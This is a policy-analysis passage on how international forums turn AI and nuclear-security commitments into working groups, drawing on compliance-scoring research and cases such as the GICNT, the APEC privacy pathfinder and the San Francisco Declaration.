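Of the requests G7 leaders made at Évian, the one to finance officials comes closest to a safety tasking, since the leaders cited the rapid advance of frontier models as their reason for it. The *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, including in the financial sector, and asks the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify best practices "as appropriate". iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that leaders would "task" officials with "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability, which would have been better wording than the leaders adopted.

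Four months later, in October, G7 finance ministers and governors met in Bangkok and approved tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, in which officials talk through their response to a simulated attack. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* quotes a Japanese official who said the authorities would use the results to revise their manuals.

It is hard to credit this to Évian. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that finance deputies had already been discussing the idea. According to HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), the cyber expert group had simulated a large cyberattack across all G7 countries on 18 May, a month before the summit. It had run a similar exercise in 2024 and adopted a strategy of holding them more often. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) had also published a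 statement on AI and cybersecurity the previous September. The leaders' request may have moved AI up the agenda, but these officials were already working on the problem. The leaders' contribution would have been easier to see if they had asked for a specific deliverable by a set date.

### How researchers score compliance

Kirton, who directs the Toronto research group that scores G7 and G20 promises, reports that G7 members have complied with their AI commitments at an average of 92%, compared with 78% across all subjects and years. He concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together, but the figure can't support that conclusion because of how the group makes its scores.

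Researchers first divide a summit's documents into individual commitments, which can number in the hundreds. They select a few "priority" commitments and look for what each member did about them between that summit and the next. Each member then receives one of three scores:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance
- 0 for work in progress, or when something outside the government's control prevented it from acting
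- −1 for complete or nearly complete failure

The researchers average the members' scores and often convert the result to a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

In the manual's example, seven of nine members comply fully, one has work in progress and one fails. The average is 6 ÷ 9, or +0.67, which converts to 83.5%. A score of 50% can mean that half the members did everything and half did nothing, or that every member started and none finished.

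Some of the rules make high scores easier to get. A government that did what the commitment requires before the summit gets +1 unless it reverses course. Researchers also don't have to show that the summit caused a government to act. When they choose commitments, they may favour those that members can fulfil within a year and for which information is available. However, one rule lowers scores by giving a member −1 if researchers search thoroughly and find no evidence either way.

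The 92% comes from only four commitments, out of the 57 on AI that Kirton counts at G7 summits from 2018 to 2024:

- Promoting workforce development and reskilling (2018): 75%
- Continuing to explore ways to advance work on AI, including sharing research and best practices (2019): 100%
- Aiming to rally partners around a human-centred approach to AI (2021): 94%
- Setting up the Hiroshima AI Process (2023): 100%

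If researchers assessed a fifth commitment and members scored 40% on it, the average would fall to 82%. None of the four requires a government to restrict what an AI developer does, and the promises of 2019 and 2021 are good examples of shallow commitments because they would be difficult to break. The 2023 score is more informative because it measures compliance with a tasking that has an actor and a date, but it covers only whether ministers set up the discussions.

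### Whether a date helps

In *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, Kirton and his colleague Jessica Rapson looked for features of a promise that go with better compliance. They analysed 277 commitments that G20 leaders made from 2008 to 2018, scoring each member separately, for a total of 5,407 assessments. They used a regression to estimate how the score changes with one feature while holding constant the other features, the year and the size of each economy.

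Commitments with a specific date had 15.12% lower compliance. Compliance was 12.33% higher when the commitment used strongly binding words such as "pledge", and 4.4% higher when G20 ministers met on the same subject. All three results were statistically significant at the 1% level.

Kirton and Rapson caution against assuming that any of the effects are causal, so these results, which seem to favour firm promises without deadlines, don't settle how to write a tasking. They consider the ministerial meeting and the binding language the most plausible causes, and they accept that leaders may still want deadlines. The model explains only about 7% of the variation in compliance. In it, compliance falls as a summit makes more commitments, reaches its lowest point at 236, and then rises, but that number is not a sound basis for planning a summit.

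The 5,407 assessments also overstate the sample size for this question. Up to twenty members are scored on each commitment, and whether it includes a date is the same for all of them. The useful sample is therefore closer to 277 commitments, only some of which are dated. Kirton and Rapson don't report adjusting for this, so their significance levels are probably too favourable.

In a later article with more data, *AI for global governance*, Rapson and Kirton again found that G20 commitments with a date had lower compliance, this time by 40%. They describe this as a change in probability, but it is almost certainly a change in the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). One of their results for G7 topics is an increase of 166%, which as a change in probability would raise an average G7 commitment's chance of success from 62% to far above 100%. Read as odds, a 40% reduction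 would lower an average G20 commitment's chance from 54% to about 41%. That is close to the first study's result, but only weakly confirms it because the two data sets overlap heavily. The new model explains 8.3% of the variation in G20 compliance. Their G7 results include no effect for dates.

Dated promises may do worse because they are harder. Leaders tend to put dates on large, measurable goals, such as the G20's 2023 promise in New Delhi to halve the digital gender gap by 2030, but don't usually put them on promises to "support" something. Neither regression controls for how difficult each promise was, so the effect of difficulty could easily be mistaken for an effect of dates. Promises that mention sums of money, which are often difficult too, did even worse in the later study, with 55% lower odds.

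Dates also make failure easier to see, and the scoring rules add to this effect. Researchers following the manual give more weight to the more specific parts of a commitment, especially a target or timetable. Suppose a government has drafted an incident form by the next summit but hasn't published it. If it had promised to "support work on" a form, it could get +1. If it had promised to publish the form by a date that has passed, it would get 0 at best. The same work would score 100% under the first promise but at most 50% under the second. This alone could produce an average gap of about 15 points, even if it affected fewer than a third of the scores.

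A government can also lose points on a long-term goal while it is still on course. If members promise to raise $100 billion over five years, the manual normally sets a target of $20 billion for the first year, so a government that plans to pay most of its share later can miss it.

Chance is a weaker explanation, though the numbers are small. *G20 Commitments, Compliance Assessments and Monitored Commitments with Catalysts, 2008–2015* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) counts 1,656 G20 commitments in those years, of which researchers monitored 127. *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type*, by the same authors (2018), reports an average of +0.37, or 68.5%, for 17 assessed commitments with a timeline. That is slightly below the 71% that Kirton and Rapson give for all G20 priority commitments, but with only 17 cases, a few unusual commitments could account for the whole difference.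 The four commitments that required the G20 to monitor its own progress did best, at +0.64, or 82%, but four is far too few to rely on.

Researchers could separate these explanations with fairly little work by rescoring the dated commitments without counting the date. If the gap disappeared, it would mainly be because dates make lateness visible. If it remained, the dated commitments would probably be harder to meet, or deadlines might do some harm, for instance because officials rush and then give up.

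Until someone does this, the regressions are a poor reason to leave a date out of a tasking. They cover promises of every kind, including economic goals that no minister controls, and writing a document is much easier than meeting those goals. The G7's two dated AI taskings both produced their results on time. Two cases prove little, but they are more like the tasking a drafter is writing than a promise about the gender gap in 2030 is.

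The other two findings need similar care. Governments may use strong words for things they already intend to do, in which case copying the words won't help. In the manual's interim results for Kananaskis, strongly worded promises scored 78% and weakly worded ones about 70%, a gap of about 8 points across 20 commitments. The manual reports the second figure as 35% because the researchers halved it as part of an adjustment for ambition.

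Ministers also tend to meet about subjects their governments already care about, which would raise compliance even if the meeting did no good. The meeting is still worth arranging because a tasking needs one anyway. The energy ministers had a meeting in October to adopt their plan, which gave the officials drafting it an earlier deadline than the leaders had set.

### Whether naming an actor helps

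In *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts, N = 151*, Bracht and Nguyen (2018) report that commitments with a "specified agent" score lower in their main model (a coefficient of −0.198), as do commitments with a timetable of more than a year (−0.270). When a commitment has both, however, the model adds 1.578. Despite the title, the regressions use only the 59 observations that remained after the researchers transformed the data.

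The 2020 version of the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual*, issued two years after Bracht and Nguyen's table, defines a "specified agent" as a specific body or initiative that members will work through or with. Its examples include the Gates Foundation, a global health fund and a debt-relief programme. The 2026 manual has a separate code for ministers, with the example "we ask our energy ministers to". If Bracht and Nguyen used the same definitions, their negative result means that G20 governments did less well on promises they meant to carry out through an outside body, perhaps because they then depended on that body or left the work to it. The result would not apply to taskings to ministers.

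The timetable codes are less clear. The 2020 manual has one code for deadlines of up to a year and another for longer ones, but it lists both "by 2015" and "by the next summit" as examples of each, so two careful researchers could code the same promise differently. The 2026 version corrects this. Bracht and Nguyen find almost no effect for short timetables (+0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero), which fits the idea that distant goals cause the trouble and deadlines within a year do little harm.

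The large positive figure can't mean what it seems to mean. If each feature were simply present or absent, a commitment with both an agent and a long timetable would gain 1.578 − 0.198 − 0.270, or 1.11 points. Added to the model's baseline of 0.538, that gives a score of about 1.65, when the highest possible score is 1. The model also includes the square of another feature, which would be pointless if the values were only 0 and 1, because squaring them changes nothing. The transformed data must therefore use some other scale, and the size of the coefficient has no plain interpretation. (The table also prints identical figures for two different terms in its second model, which looks like a copying error.)

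Only the direction is worth considering. Long-term promises may do better when a particular organisation is responsible for them, because an organisation such as the OECD remains after the host government's year ends. The Hiroshima process fits this explanation. It began under Japan's presidency in 2023, and the OECD was running its reporting framework under Canada's in 2025. The table can't establish the point with 59 observations and uncertain codes, but a drafter whose task will take longer than one presidency has good practical reasons to name a body that will still be there at the end.

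## Set up the working group and choose its lead

Ministers who receive a tasking rarely write the document themselves. They pass the work to officials, who need instructions of their own and someone in charge. For the nine governments that want a common form for reporting AI incidents, the terms of reference could fit on one page:

> The working group will draft one form on which AI developers will report serious incidents to members' authorities. It will not discuss penalties. The form will be at most three pages, with instructions for filling it in. The group will complete a draft by 31 March and a final version by 15 June, so that ministers can adopt it by 30 June. Four governments will each send one official, and the other five may comment on the draft until 30 April. All four officials must agree on decisions. If they still disagree on a point after two meetings, the lead will send both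 versions to the ministers. The lead ministry will assign two people full time to the secretariat. The group will close on 30 June unless the ministers renew it.

### What each clause settles

The second sentence of this mandate may be more useful than the first, because a government that wants heavy fines for late reports will bring them up whenever it can, and the lead needs grounds to stop the discussion. With a narrow mandate, members also know whom to send, since a form needs people who handle incident reports and a debate about fines needs lawyers. A wide mandate makes sense when members don't yet know where the difficulty lies. They can give the group a broad subject for two months and ask it to propose a narrower one by the end.

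If the terms don't name a product, nobody can tell whether the group has finished. The Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction, which the G8 launched in 2002, gave its nuclear and radiological security group purposes such as carrying out an action plan and complementing the work of other organisations. Officials could pursue those purposes for any number of years. Some groups exist mainly to keep officials in touch, which can be worthwhile, but ministers should know this when they set one up so that they don't expect a document from it.

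The date of the first draft often matters more than the final deadline. Governments can agree on the general idea of a form for months and discover their objections only when they see the questions. An early draft leaves time to deal with those objections and lets ministers see whether the group is working at all.

Four officials can write a form faster than nine, but the five governments left out may reject a text they didn't help write, so the terms give them a month to comment. It is harder to decide what role companies should have, because they know which questions their engineers can answer but also have an interest in keeping the form short. The group can ask them to try out the draft without giving them a say in the final wording.

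Governments join groups that decide by consensus because nobody can outvote them, but the rule lets the most reluctant member control the text. *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (Holgate, 2025) reports that countries that have long challenged the International Atomic Energy Agency's role in nuclear security blocked consensus on the conclusions of the agency's 2024 conference on the subject. Majority voting prevents this, though a government that loses the vote can simply ignore a voluntary product. Officials who draft for ministers have an easier option. They can agree on most of the form and send the ministers two versions of the rest. The two-meeting limit exists because officials dislike bothering their ministers and may otherwise keep negotiating.

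A lead without staff can chair meetings but can't do much between them, and that is when most of the work gets done. Someone has to circulate drafts, record which government objected to which line, and chase those who don't reply. *Ten Years of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, by Erästö and Herbach, describes a questionnaire on sharing information during a nuclear security incident that was sent to the 28 EU member states. Only ten answered. If the lead ministry leaves the chasing to an official who already has a full-time job, a draft due in March may well arrive in May. Members can prevent this by choosing a lead that offers staff, by lending the lead their own officials, or by asking an organisation such as the OECD to run the secretariat, though that organisation would need money for the extra work.

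The end date matters most in forums that change hosts every year. When the United States took over the G20 and abolished most of its working groups, a group with a half-finished document could have lost its mandate. Officials can protect the work by finishing before the handover, asking the next host to approve the terms at the start, or placing the group under an organisation that doesn't change hosts. An end date also means ministers must decide openly whether to renew a group. Without that decision, a group can continue to exist only on paper, like the Nuclear Security Contact Group, which Holgate calls "moribund".

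### One lead, two leads or an independent expert

A single lead government provides the staff, writes the first draft and has to explain any delay. This arrangement suits a product that members want and don't expect to fight over, such as an incident form. But the first draft usually settles much of the final text, so other members may suspect the lead of designing the form around its own laws. The work also stops if the lead loses interest.

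Governments from rival blocs may refuse to work under a lead from the other side. Two co-leads, one from each bloc, can reassure both sides and bring in countries that neither could attract alone. But the group then depends on two governments. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of withdrawing in any year, independently of the other. A single lead has a 59% chance of lasting five years. With two co-leads, the group's chance of lasting that long is 35% if it needs both and 83% if either may continue alone.

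If rival co-leads quarrel, the group loses both at once, and each may then claim the right to continue without the other. The group's terms should name a third member to take over if the co-leads can no longer work together. That member should already be doing some of the work, so that it has the files and contacts it needs.

An independent expert has no government's position to defend and may know the subject better than any diplomat in the group. Members who wouldn't accept a draft from a rival government might accept one from a respected scientist. But the expert can't give orders to officials, usually has another job, and can't commit any government to the result. An expert lead needs a secretariat that someone else pays for and a body that is ready to adopt the text.

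### The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism

The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT) had co-leads from rival blocs for about sixteen years. It started with principles about as general as those on AI. Vladimir Putin and George W. Bush announced it at the G8 summit in St Petersburg on 15 July 2006, and that October officials from 13 countries met in Rabat and adopted eight principles. *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, a chronology by the US nonprofit NTI, sets out all eight principles in full. They range from securing nuclear material and detecting smuggling to denying terrorists money and sharing information, but none specifies who should do what by when.

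The low threshold for joining helped the partnership grow. A state only had to write a letter endorsing the principles and get the two co-chairs' agreement. Membership reached 82 by June 2010. The partners met often in those years and held some exercises, including one in 2008 in which Kazakhstan and eight other states practised their response to terrorists seizing a nuclear facility near Almaty. But they had no body to coordinate the work and hadn't chosen among the eight principles.

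At Abu Dhabi in June 2010, the partners adopted new terms of reference that set out their roles and how they would make decisions. They created an Implementation and Assessment Group to coordinate the practical work and chose Spain to lead it. They also picked two priorities: nuclear detection (finding smuggled material) and nuclear forensics (working out where seized material came from). Erästö and Herbach explain that the partners chose these subjects largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was not yet actively working on them.

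The Netherlands took charge of the detection group in September 2010, and Australia led the forensics group. A third group, on emergency response, came a year after the reform. Spain proposed the subject because there had been no sustained international effort on it. The partners agreed in June 2011, Morocco became the lead, and the group first met in February 2012.

Leads could step down without ending the work. South Korea replaced Spain as coordinator in 2013. In 2015 the Netherlands replaced South Korea, and Finland took over the detection group. The plenary, a meeting of all partners held roughly every two years, decided by consensus if a majority of partners attended, and could vote if consensus failed. Britain paid for a special adviser to the coordinator. These arrangements cover most of what good terms of reference should include, although the partners kept their terms of reference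 secret. One IAEA official complained that it wasn't entirely clear in Vienna how the partners set their priorities.

Scoop's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* (2012) reprints a joint statement in which the working group leads describe their methods. Early in its drafting, Australia's group held a seminar and tabletop exercise with the European Union's research centre in Karlsruhe to find out where policymakers had trouble with forensics and sharing information. It completed a guide for them by March 2012, about eighteen months after it began. The Dutch-led group drafted its second guide online, then reviewed it in person at a meeting in Croatia.

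Morocco's group first agreed on a document that defined the group's scope. Its main product would be a guide for countries with few resources on how to build an emergency response system. The group published a guide to response frameworks in 2015, three years after its first meeting.

Erästö and Herbach count eight guidance documents from the three groups. The chair of the 2016 anniversary meeting counted seven, in a summary reported by the Arms Control Association. The chair may have left out the first detection guide, which apparently dates from 2009, before the detection group existed. Either way, the partners wrote nearly all their guidance after they had named leads and narrowed the subjects.

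The effect on exercises is less clear. *Ten Years* lists three exercises in 2008, two in 2009, one in 2010, three each in 2011 and 2012, and one in 2013. The number rose to five a year only in 2014 and 2015. By then the IAEA was publishing more guidance of its own, and the partners had turned from writing documents to practising. In one 2015 exercise, a mock trial in The Hague, participants applied nuclear forensics to a court case.

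The Dutch and Finnish foreign ministries commissioned the fullest assessment of the GICNT while their countries held two of its lead posts, which was a conflict of interest. Most of the people Erästö and Herbach interviewed for it were positive. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, credited the GICNT with a long series of exercises that wouldn't otherwise have happened and that found and helped fix weaknesses in emergency response. William Tobey, a former US official, thought its main achievement might be the routine contacts between officials, which outsiders hardly see.

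Nobody measured whether countries became better at stopping nuclear terrorism. The Arms Control Association reported that Thomas Countryman, a US assistant secretary of state, told the 2015 plenary that all participating countries had improved their capacity since 2006, but no international body was monitoring them, so his claim could not be checked. The available figures suggest that a minority of countries did most of the work. On average, 19 states took part in the seminars, workshops and exercises for which Erästö and Herbach found attendance records, out of a membership that had reached 86. Of the 30 countries that hosted events, 25 had attended the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, so they were probably interested in the subject already. One interviewee estimated that not quite half of the partners sent the people with the most relevant expertise.

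Bunn also objected to the choice of subjects. All three groups dealt mainly with material that had already gone missing, while the partnership paid little attention to preventing theft from nuclear facilities, which he considers probably the most important way to reduce the risk. Officials replied that the IAEA was responsible for facilities. Narrow mandates usually have this drawback. The groups avoided duplicating the IAEA's work and finished their guides, but the most important problem was outside their remit. The exclusion would have been easier to defend if the partners had checked whether the IAEA was doing enough.

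In 2016 the GICNT's joint US–Russian leadership looked like a strength. Erästö and Herbach called the initiative a particularly stable platform for cooperation between the two countries, and it had continued through the tensions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Its partners included all eight countries with the largest stocks of material usable in nuclear weapons, among them China, India, Israel and Pakistan. These governments probably would not all have joined an initiative led by the United States or Russia alone.

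According to the Arms Control Association, the partners had adopted the working groups partly to make the GICNT last. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the GICNT paused all official meetings, including working group meetings, until further notice, according to its website. Holgate, a former US ambassador in Vienna, says the GICNT was suspended because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together. The invasion also put at risk the two countries' wider cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons (Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues, 2024).

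The pause stopped all three groups even though other countries had led them. Under the 2016 terms, the co-chairs oversaw the coordinator's group and ran the plenary. Partners elected the co-chairs by majority every four years, so in principle they could replace them, but they had held those elections at plenaries, which the co-chairs organised. A clause handing the technical work to the coordinator if the co-chairs fell out might have kept the detection and forensics groups going. It might also have failed, since many partners probably didn't want to sit in any meeting with Russia in 2022, whatever the terms of reference said.

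The United States and others created a successor to the GICNT, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism. Laili (2025), in *Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism (Global FTPRNT)*, reports that Romania and the United States organised its meeting in Bucharest in November 2024, with more than 200 participants from 63 countries. That is well short of the GICNT's 90 members, but not all GICNT members attended its meetings either, and only 56 of the 76 members at the time came to Madrid in 2008. A new group can therefore match the old one's attendance within a few years, though it may not recover the cooperation between rivals that made the old one unusual.

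China and the United States now face a similar choice on AI. In September 2026 they discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. By mid-November it was not yet operational, and the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). This mechanism has to have two leads because it connects two governments. They can make it more reliable by naming duty officers and deputies on each side, and by agreeing beforehand that the channel stays open when other talks stop. An incident warning would matter most during a crisis, when senior officials are least likely to be on good terms.

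### Working groups on AI

The European Union used independent experts to draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI. On 30 September 2024 the European Commission opened the process with nearly a thousand participants and named chairs for four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

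The AI Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, which gave the chairs seven months. They published three drafts for comment and delivered the final version on 10 July, ten weeks late but before the rules it explains took effect on 2 August. The chairs' independence probably helped rival companies discuss the drafts, but the process also had advantages that few international groups can match. The Commission's AI Office supplied a secretariat, the law set the deadline, and companies knew the rules would apply to them whether or not they liked the code. Even so, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

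Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that 45 countries, not including China, had joined the United States' political declaration on the responsible military use of AI by November 2023. The declaration contained ten measures. In March 2024, delegates met near Washington and set up three groups to work for a year. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance (showing that a system works as intended), Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability, and Austria led the one on oversight.

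Pairing a large military power with a smaller state may have helped spread ownership of the process. But accountability and oversight are subjects with no defined end product, so officials can discuss them for a year without anyone knowing whether they are behind. The ten measures would have made better mandates, because a group could have taken one and written, for example, a checklist for defence ministries to use before approving a new system. Co-leadership also had limits, since none of the five lead governments could speak for China, whose armed forces many other governments most wanted to influence.

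**New Delhi.** India prepared for its February 2026 summit in seven groups, one for each pillar or "chakra" of the eventual declaration. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists the subjects, which include skills, access to AI, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, scientific discovery and economic growth. One group dealt specifically with safe and trusted AI.

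Breadth helped the declaration gain signatures. The United States and China both endorsed it, and within days of the summit 89 countries and the European Union had done so. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. According to an AFP report in Daily Sabah (2026), the text contained no concrete commitments, although it highlighted several voluntary initiatives. Groups that contribute to a declaration have reason to write paragraphs everyone can accept, since one objection can hold up the whole text. An organiser that wants something more definite from such a group can ask for a separate document that only the interested countries have to adopt.

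Of these three processes, the EU's had the clearest product and delivered it. The EU groups had independent chairs, but they also had staff, a legal deadline and a regulator waiting for the text, so the choice of chairs does not explain all of that success. An expert chair appointed by a summit without any of those supports would be in a much weaker position.

### The groups promised at San Francisco

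The newest AI working groups don't yet have leads, at least publicly. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants in its supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The others were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, in which the signatories resolve to establish working groups "so that common purpose may be carried into common practice". An accompanying State Department note proposes five:

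- Policy frameworks that favour innovation
- Adoption of AI in key sectors
- Cooperation on supply chains
- "Safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
- Security and resilience of AI

Neither the declaration nor the note names a lead, a product or a date for any of them. That is normal on the day of signing, and the GICNT took nearly four years to reach the same point. The signatories have done some of the groundwork by agreeing on what they want to protect. They define sensitive technologies partly by the harm that would follow if a hostile actor acquired them, and they define critical infrastructure to include ports, energy and digital platforms. But they didn't fully agree on what to call the subject. The text uses the term "super intelligence", which, according to a footnote, means artificial intelligence for some participants.

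The fifth group's work is the closest to AI safety. Its members could first draft a list of minimum measures for protecting model weights, about which companies have published very little, and deliver it by April 2027. The signatories are already partners, so they hardly need co-leads from different blocs. Choosing a single lead other than the United States would have some advantages, because the United States already convenes the whole initiative and every group would otherwise depend on one government. The best candidate is whichever member offers two or three security specialists for six months.

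They should also settle early who can join and on what terms. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. New members bring expertise, but they will want changes to drafts that the first ten have already negotiated. A sensible rule would let newcomers comment on the current draft and participate fully in the next product. China is unlikely to join. VOA reported that its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to the declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groupings, so the groups would need another channel to share anything they write about AI incidents with Beijing.

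## Start with willing countries when not all agree

The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration could begin without China because they had never planned to include it. Organisers usually face a harder choice because they want every member of a forum to take part, but only some are ready. They can keep negotiating until everyone agrees, or let the willing members begin and invite the others to join later.

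### What a small group gains and gives up

Suppose nine governments want an incident form and five are ready to adopt it now, but the other four don't want reports to name companies. If all nine keep negotiating, they may need another year, and naming the company will probably become optional. The five could instead start using the full form in June and have forty reports by the following spring. Those reports would be much better evidence than another meeting on whether companies stop cooperating when they are named, as the four fear.

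The five also take some risks. If most developers of advanced AI have their headquarters in the other four countries, the new system will miss the incidents that matter most. The five will also have decided what counts as a serious incident and how soon companies must report it before the other four have a say. A government that joins later has to accept those rules or ask the five to change a system their companies already use. It may refuse rules it would have accepted if it had helped write them.

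The first volunteers may also have the least to change. Their high compliance would then mean little, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties.

How much these risks matter depends on the task. A government that locks up its own radioactive material makes theft less likely whatever its neighbours do, so even two countries can make a useful start. A certificate that companies show to foreign authorities is of little use until many countries recognise it. If one country controls something the work requires, a majority without that country may be unable to do the work.

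### The APEC privacy pathfinder

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, including the United States, China, Japan and Russia. It works by consensus, but in 2001 its leaders agreed to allow "pathfinder" initiatives, in which members that are ready begin a project and the others may join later.

One pathfinder dealt with personal data. APEC ministers had endorsed a Privacy Framework in 2004, according to Cybil Portal's *Data Privacy Pathfinder*, an entry in a catalogue of cybersecurity projects. The framework's nine principles were sensible and general. Organisations should collect only relevant data, tell people how they will use it, keep it secure, and remain accountable for it when they pass it on. But if a company endorsed all nine and sent customer records from Tokyo to Manila, people in either city might have no way to know whether it followed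 them.

The pathfinder began in 2007. Cybil Portal lists five objectives: conceptual principles, consultation, practical documents, implementation, and education and outreach. The main product would be a system of Cross-Border Privacy Rules consistent with the 2004 framework. Officials divided the work into nine projects:

- A self-assessment guide for companies
- Criteria for the bodies that would certify companies
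- A procedure for reviewing a company's answers
- A directory of certified companies
- A directory of officials to contact in each economy
- A template for cooperation between enforcement authorities
- A template for handling complaints across borders
- Rules for governing the system
- A pilot to try out the documents

Other organisers could copy this division. A few officials could write most of these documents without waiting for the others, and some documents were useful before the whole system existed. The work on enforcement, for example, led to a 2010 arrangement that let privacy authorities help with each other's investigations.

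APEC leaders endorsed the complete system in Honolulu in November 2011. To take part, an economy must have an authority that can enforce the rules against companies and plan to use at least one approved certifier. A company answers fifty questions about how it handles personal data. The certifier checks the answers, asks for changes where necessary, and adds the company to the public directory. If the company later breaks its promises, the certifier can suspend it and the authority can act under domestic law.

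The pathfinder therefore turned general principles into rules that companies could adopt and authorities could enforce. None of the international AI statements has done this by itself. But the leaders did not endorse the system until seven years after the framework and four years after the volunteers began.

Uptake was also limited, with only nine of APEC's 21 economies joining. The United States joined in 2012, followed by Mexico, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Chinese Taipei (APEC's name for Taiwan) and, in 2020, the Philippines. China, Russia, Indonesia and Vietnam were among the twelve that stayed out. Several of the nine went years without approving a certifier of their own, which made it harder for their companies to take part.

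A certificate mainly helps a company send data between two participating economies. Nine of APEC's 21 economies participate, forming 36 of the 210 possible pairs (n economies form n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs), so the system covers about 17% of the possible routes. Trade isn't spread evenly, and the route between the United States and Japan matters more than most. Still, the first economies to join gained little at the start, and those outside had little reason to hurry.

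The certificate also didn't replace domestic law, so a company in a country with strict rules had to satisfy both. It was little help with the European Union's rules, which many large companies already had to follow. The EU had no part in writing the system, and when it recognised Japan's data protection as adequate in 2019, it didn't accept APEC certification as a basis for sending Europeans' data from Japan to other countries.

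It's hard to say how much of the low uptake came from starting with volunteers. China and the United States regulate data so differently that waiting for consensus might have produced no system. But the volunteers wrote rules that suited economies with an active privacy authority and organisations able to certify companies. Economies without these had to create them before joining, and participants could have offered more help with that.

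In April 2022, seven of the nine announced a Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum outside APEC, and Australia and Mexico joined them later. Countries beyond the Pacific can take part in it, and the United Kingdom became an associate in 2023. Setting up the forum outside APEC also dealt with a weakness of the pathfinder approach, which had let willing economies start without China and Russia but kept the system within APEC, where either could block changes.

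However, moving the system out of APEC probably made the twelve other economies less likely to join. They can still apply, but the group that began as the first stage of a regional scheme is now separate, and the people who run the system no longer need to persuade them. Organisers of an AI group should decide at the start who can change its rules and whether countries outside the parent forum can join, because both questions become harder to settle once companies depend on the system.

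### Joint statements at the Nuclear Security Summits

Leaders held four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016 to keep nuclear and radioactive material away from terrorists. At the 2014 summit in The Hague, 53 countries adopted a communiqué by consensus, and each government could also make its own promises. Since the 2012 Seoul summit, countries had also been able to offer what diplomats called a "gift basket". One or more countries drafted a joint statement on a specific subject, and the other participants could choose whether to sign it.

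In *The Nuclear Security Summit*, Cann, Davenport and Parker (2015) examined what had happened to 15 of these statements by March 2015. The results for five show how much the statements varied.

| Joint statement | Signatories | What they had done | What they had not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of nuclear material in transport, led by Japan | 5 | Set up a working group and held an exercise in Tokyo in 2013 | Attracted any new signatories since 2012 |
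| New low-enriched fuel for research reactors | 5 | Made the fuel powder and brought in Germany | Produced a working fuel, because a test failed |
| Medical isotopes made without highly enriched uranium by 2015 | 4 | Kept the Belgian plant on schedule | Converted the Dutch plant, which slipped to at least 2017 |
| Securing the most dangerous radioactive sources by 2016 | 23 | All registered support for an international code of conduct | Five had not registered support for its guidance on trade |
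| Applying international nuclear security guidance at home | 35 | Opened the initiative to every member of the IAEA | Sent the agency any reports or attracted new countries |

The fuel project is a good example of work that suits a small group. Highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb, and many research reactors still ran on it. The United States supplied South Korea with 110 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and South Korea made 100 kilograms of uranium-molybdenum powder from it. A French company would then manufacture the fuel, and France and Belgium would test it in their reactors. The partners had to return to smaller samples after the failed test. But they had the uranium, factories and reactors they needed, so no country outside the group could stop them.

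Cann and colleagues conclude that statements with clear deliverables, follow-up between signatories and public reporting were more successful than those with vague promises and timetables. This supports specific mandates, but the evidence isn't strong. It comes mostly from governments' own documents and conversations with officials, and governments may write the clearest promises about tasks they already know how to do.

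The isotope statement was fairly clear, but the work it promised still fell behind schedule. A group of critics led by the coordinator of a project at the University of Texas blamed the company that owned the Dutch plant for refusing American money and technical help. Dutch and American officials denied this and cited technical problems. Because the statement had set a deadline, the delay was obvious enough for outsiders to demand an explanation.

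A deadline can also change who is willing to sign. Governments issued a statement on radioactive sources in 2012, and the 2014 version added a promise to secure the most dangerous ones by 2016. Nine earlier signatories, including Finland, Indonesia, Poland and Spain, didn't sign the new version, while the United States and the United Kingdom signed for the first time. Cann and colleagues don't give the nine countries' reasons, so the deadline may not have been the cause. Still, 23 governments accepted a promise with a deadline, which would probably have been weaker in a consensus text.

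It was harder to tell whether they kept it. The IAEA didn't publish the dates when countries registered support for its guidance, so its list didn't show which of them had acted since the summit.

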